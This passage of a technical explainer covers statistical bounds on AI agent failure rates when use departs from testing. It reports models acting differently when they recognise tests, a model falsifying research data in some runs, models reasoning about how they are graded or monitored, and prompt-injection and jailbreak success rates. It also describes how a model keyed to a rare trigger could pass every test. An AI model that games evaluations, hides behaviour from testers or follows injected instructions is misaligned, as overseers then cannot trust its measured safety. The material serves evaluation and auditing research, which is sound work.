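Drawing the test tasks at random from actual use solves most of this problem. With 299 such tasks and no failures, the 1% limit covers the whole mixture, including types of task the tester has never thought of. Before release, she may have only a log of requests to an earlier agent. If she checks 598 random requests from the log and all of them fit types in her test, the missing types probably make up less than 0.5% of requests. If the new agent then completes 598 tasks of the tested types without a failure, in the proportions found in the log, its failure rate on those types is probably below 0.5% too, which keeps the total under 1%.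 Classifying a request takes much less time than running the agent on it, but the new agent's users may not ask for the same things as the old one's.

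## What if the system or its surroundings change after the test?

A test on whole runs measures the failure rate under the conditions in which the tester ran it, and those conditions may change. The developer may update the agent or give it new tools, users may bring different work, and attackers will try inputs that nobody tested. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently during it. More runs don't help with any of this, because they only make the tester surer of the failure rate under test conditions.

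### How far use may differ from the test

Total variation, η, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event. If one distribution describes runs in the test and the other describes runs in use, "the agent fails" is one such event, so

|p_use − p_test| ≤ η.

If the test leaves out a kind of task that makes up 2% of use, η is at least 2%. To pass an agent under a limit of 0.1% with this bound, the upper limit from the test and η must add up to less than 0.1%. More clean runs don't reduce η, so no number of them would be enough to pass the agent in this case.

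Checking that η is so small takes many requests. If one kind of task made up 1% of the test and makes up 1.1% of use, that difference alone puts η at 0.1%. Telling those two shares apart takes at least about 54,000 requests on average, the same minimum as for telling a failure rate of 1.1% from a limit of 1%.

Even careful simulations are much further from actual use. In the simulation on Codex tasks for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a language model generated the tools' replies. OpenAI then showed a judge model pairs of runs, one simulated and one real, and the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. It was therefore right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No judge of such pairs can be right more often than ½ + η, so η was at least 7.4%, or 74 times a limit of 0.1%. Some of this difference arose because other models had produced the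 real runs, and most of it may have nothing to do with failures. But the total variation bound applies equally to harmless and harmful differences, so the tester needs another reason to believe these are harmless.

A limit on the ratio of new to old request frequencies is more useful for rare failures than a limit on total variation. If no request has become more than three times as common, and the agent treats each request as before, its failure rate can't more than triple. Suppose branch deletions rise from 1% to 3% of tasks and the agent's tested failure rate was 0.02%. The ratio limits the new failure rate to 0.06%, while total variation limits it only to 2.02%. If a new kind of request appears, the ratio is infinite and gives no limit.

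### Updates, new instructions and longer runs

Training a model on harmless tasks can change its behaviour elsewhere. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

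Commercial updates can also make a model less safe in some respects. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi, both had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI therefore adjusted how the models respond to high-risk requests.

A single change to the instructions can matter just as much. In simulated cybersecurity exercises for the GPT-6 Astra card, AISI saw malicious actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The 29.2% that AISI published elsewhere evidently comes from a different set of runs.) A result under one set of instructions therefore can't be used for the other. Even 2 failures in 500 runs wouldn't satisfy a 1% limit at δ = 5%, which requires at least 628 runs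 if two fail.

New tools or memory may also let an agent work for longer. If the risk per step stays the same, an agent that fails on 0.05% of its 100-step runs will fail on about 0.5% of 1,000-step runs. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, and advises matching tests to the tasks and run lengths of actual use. It turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use.

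### Users and attackers

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding traffic gives a small example of how the way a system is used can change. Models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored more often than in the same measurement for GPT-5.6. OpenAI attributes the increase to a change in the conversations themselves.

Attackers change their inputs deliberately. One of the card's tests uses a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote against earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expects those earlier models to do badly on it. Astra may have scored high partly because nobody had yet had time to tailor attacks to it.

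An attacker who can try more times is much more likely to succeed, even if nothing else changes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios. If every attempt had the same chance, that would be about 0.6% per attempt, which is under a limit of 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time.

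### When the model recognises the test

Suppose the agent recognises a share w of its test runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails in the others at the same rate p as in use. The tester then observes a failure rate of (1 − w)p, as with a judge that misses a share w of the failures. Showing that p is below p0 therefore takes about 3/((1 − w)p0) runs without a failure.

| Share of test runs recognised | Clean runs needed for a limit of 1%, δ = 5% |
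|---|---|
| 0% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 90% | 2,995 |
| 99% | 29,956 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

The tester also has to know w. If she assumes it is 50% but it is really 99%, her 598 clean runs show only that the agent fails on less than about half of its tasks.

Recent measurements of w are high and rising, though most count only the runs in which the model mentions the test in its reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. OpenAI later found that models from o3 onwards reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during some training aimed purely at ability. The increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and games. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went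 from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

In OpenAI's coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, while the rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. In Apollo's tests, Astra showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

Apollo's tests also show that even a large sample can prove little if the model may have recognised the test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs, whose prompts explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, 20,000 clean runs put the rate below 0.015%. If Astra had recognised half of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 10,000 would count, and the limit would be 0.03%. If it had recognised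 99%, the limit would be 1.5%. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of being tested and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to count when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic describes the rates of this awareness in its model Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and reports that a simple classifier trained on their internal activations could tell test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one of each, it would identify which was which more than 70% of the time. But a model that carries this information doesn't necessarily act on it, and the classifier may have picked up on differences in topic or format.

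### Does awareness make a model look safer?

The (1 − w)p formula assumes that a model behaves perfectly when it recognises a test. More generally, let r be its failure rate when it believes it is being tested, p its rate when it doesn't, and v the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. The failure rate in use then exceeds the rate in the test by

(w − v)(p − r).

If r is higher than p, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

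In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models all respected warnings less often in a test called Respecting Warnings than in similar situations in real coding traffic, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

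The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed its purpose correctly. They succeeded in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that a model's awareness of being tested can lead a tester to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour.

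More worryingly, a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. With a 10% limit, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line and fail without it. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

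Other findings suggest a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing these signs is a useful way to estimate p − r, although a model with altered activations is strictly a different policy.

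The effect differs between models, so a developer has to measure it for each one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not doing this in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or nothing in the report about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the failure rate.

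In its coding simulation, OpenAI tried discarding the tasks on which either model's output, Astra's or Sol's, mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks, so the difference between the models doesn't seem to depend on those mentions. Discarding runs is riskier when testing one model against an absolute limit, because the most dangerous tasks may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, and the remaining runs would then include too few of them.

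Disguising tests better may not be a lasting solution. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that a model can always wait for a sign that is easy to check but testers can't produce. One example is the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A model that misbehaved only after seeing the correct factors would pass every test. So to rely on tests of ordinary behaviour, a tester needs an independent reason to believe the model isn't gaming them. Training the model on the task first makes it much harder to hide an ability, but doesn't show what the model would choose to do without that training.

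### Bounding a rate that keeps changing

Tests during actual use avoid much of this problem, and the failure rate doesn't have to be constant if the conclusion is only about its average. Let p_i be the probability that the agent fails on run i, given everything that happened before that run. As in the betting tests, the capital starts at 1. A clean run multiplies it by e^(p_i), and a failure sets it to zero. The expected factor is (1 − p_i)e^(p_i), which is never more than 1, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

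The tester can't calculate this capital because she doesn't know the p_i, but she can still bound their average. After n clean runs, the capital equals e raised to the sum of the p_i, so with 95% confidence that sum is below ln 20, or about 3. The average failure rate over those runs is therefore below 3/n. The rule of three holds even if the agent, its users and its attackers change after every run.

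To allow for failures, the tester can choose a positive number λ in advance and multiply the capital by e^(c·p_i − λX_i) instead, where c = 1 − e^(−λ) and X_i is 1 for a failure. After k failures in n runs, the upper limit on the average rate is

(λk + ln(1/δ)) / (cn).

With λ = 0.7, ten failures in 2,000 runs give a limit of 0.99%, regardless of which runs failed. An exact one-sided binomial limit, which assumes a constant failure rate, is 0.85%. The tester can also check the new limit after every run without losing the guarantee.

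An average failure rate can hide a recent increase. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of its first 1,900 tasks and then, after an update, on 5% of the next 100. The tester will see about seven failures and conclude that the average rate is below 0.78%, although the current rate is five times the 1% limit. If she looks only at the last 100 tasks, even zero failures would show only that the rate is below 3%. No test can guarantee anything about the next period without an assumption that links it to this one, because two agents that will behave differently tomorrow can produce the same data today.

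### Choosing among prompts while the tasks change

A developer who tests one prompt in January and another in March may end up comparing the months. Running every prompt on every task avoids this. For each task, the difference between two prompts' results lies between −1 and 1, and a version of Hoeffding's bound holds for such differences even if their expected value changes from task to task. Suppose that, on average over the period, the best of ten prompts beats each rival by 5 percentage points. To find it with 95% confidence, the developer needs

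2 ln(9/0.05)/0.05²,

or about 4,150 tasks and 41,500 runs. This is slightly fewer than the 48,000 runs of the uniform plan for unchanging conditions, because the developer compares the results directly instead of estimating each rate.

Methods that save runs by dropping trailing candidates early lose their guarantee when the tasks change. A prompt that is well behind after 1,337 tasks may still be the best over the whole period if the later tasks suit it. Track-and-stop has the same weakness because it uses early results to decide how often to run each candidate. Running every prompt for the whole period finds the one that did best in that period, but it may not be the best in the next.

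### Comparing an update with the certified version

Instead of repeating a whole test after every update, an auditor can check whether the system still behaves like the version that passed. Richter and colleagues call this behaviour-shift auditing. The auditor needs only to send prompts to both versions and score the answers from 0 to 1:

1. Give the next prompt to the certified version and the current one, and score the two answers, b and b′.
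2. Multiply the capital, which starts at 1, by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/e^ε. Here φ is a small neural network whose output stays between −q and q for some q below one half, and ε is the change that the auditor will tolerate.
3. If the capital has reached 1/δ, raise the alarm.
4. Otherwise retrain φ on all the scores so far, so that it would have made the capital grow as fast as possible, and go back to the first step.

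The auditor trains φ only on earlier prompts, so φ can't be fitted to chance differences in the next pair of answers. If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average difference that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. If the distance is greater than ε and the network learns well enough, the auditor is certain to raise the alarm eventually.

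Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models, saved ten altered versions of each, and tested for any change in toxicity with δ = 5%. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and more heavily altered versions took fewer prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. In a test of translation quality, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 from a much better translator.

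A change takes longer to detect when failures are rare. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1% and the auditor tolerates no change, each new failure can at most double the capital, so the alarm requires at least five new failures. Even with the best possible φ from the start, reaching the alarm takes about 700 prompts on average, or 1,400 runs.

Tolerances are also hard to set for a strict limit. In their strictest test with a tolerance, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. For yes/no results, that tolerance would let the failure rate rise by at least 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times a limit of 0.1%.

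The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed changes, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the system still passes. A developer could avoid an alarm by stopping the test after 50 prompts. But the auditor can also count the current version's failures as in an ordinary test. If it had none on 700 randomly drawn prompts, its failure rate is below about 0.43% with 95% confidence. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which a rare trigger sets off, and that behaviour such as deception is difficult to score. A model that recognises the audit prompts could also behave like the certified version during the audit and differently in use.

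### Carrying a guarantee to a nearby policy

Sometimes a developer wants to know how unsafe a new policy could be before running it at all. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, provide a bound for this. Suppose the tested policy fails with probability at most p_base, and in every state the new policy takes each action at most α times as often. As in off-policy evaluation, the environment's probabilities cancel, so no run of T steps can be more than α^T times as probable as before. Adding up all the runs that fail gives

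p_new ≤ p_base × α^T.

Cloete and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. They concluded from about 10,000 runs of a cautious policy that its failure rate was below 0.9%, with a one in ten million chance of error. They then trained a faster policy and adjusted its action probabilities at every step to stay within the permitted ratio. With T = 21 and α = 1.12, the bound on the failure rate rose to about 10%, but successful runs became only 2% shorter. The bound became useless at α of about 1.25, where it reached 100%.

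The policies were much safer than this suggests. Running each new policy 1,000 times gave upper limits of around 2.5% for ratios up to 1.25. Direct testing was therefore far more informative, but it required running policies whose safety was still in doubt.

The bound gets worse very quickly as runs get longer, which is why Cloete and colleagues cut the maximum length from 100 steps to 21:

| Steps per run | Growth of the bound at α = 1.01 | Largest α that at most doubles it |
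|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.2 times | 1.034 |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 1.007 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 times | 1.0007 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴³ times | 1.00007 |

Retraining a language model slightly changes the probabilities of nearly all its tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, even a ratio of 1.001 between each token's new and old probabilities multiplies the bound by about 22,000. If the update adds a tool that the old agent never had, the ratio is infinite and the old runs give no bound.

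The bound is more useful when a change affects only a few steps. Suppose a new filter on the agent's commands can change its choices at no more than five points in a run, and makes no command more than 1.5 times as likely. The failure rate can then rise by a factor of at most 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, however long the run is. An agent certified to fail in at most 0.01% of runs would still be under a limit of 0.1%, as long as its users and tools behave as they did in the test.
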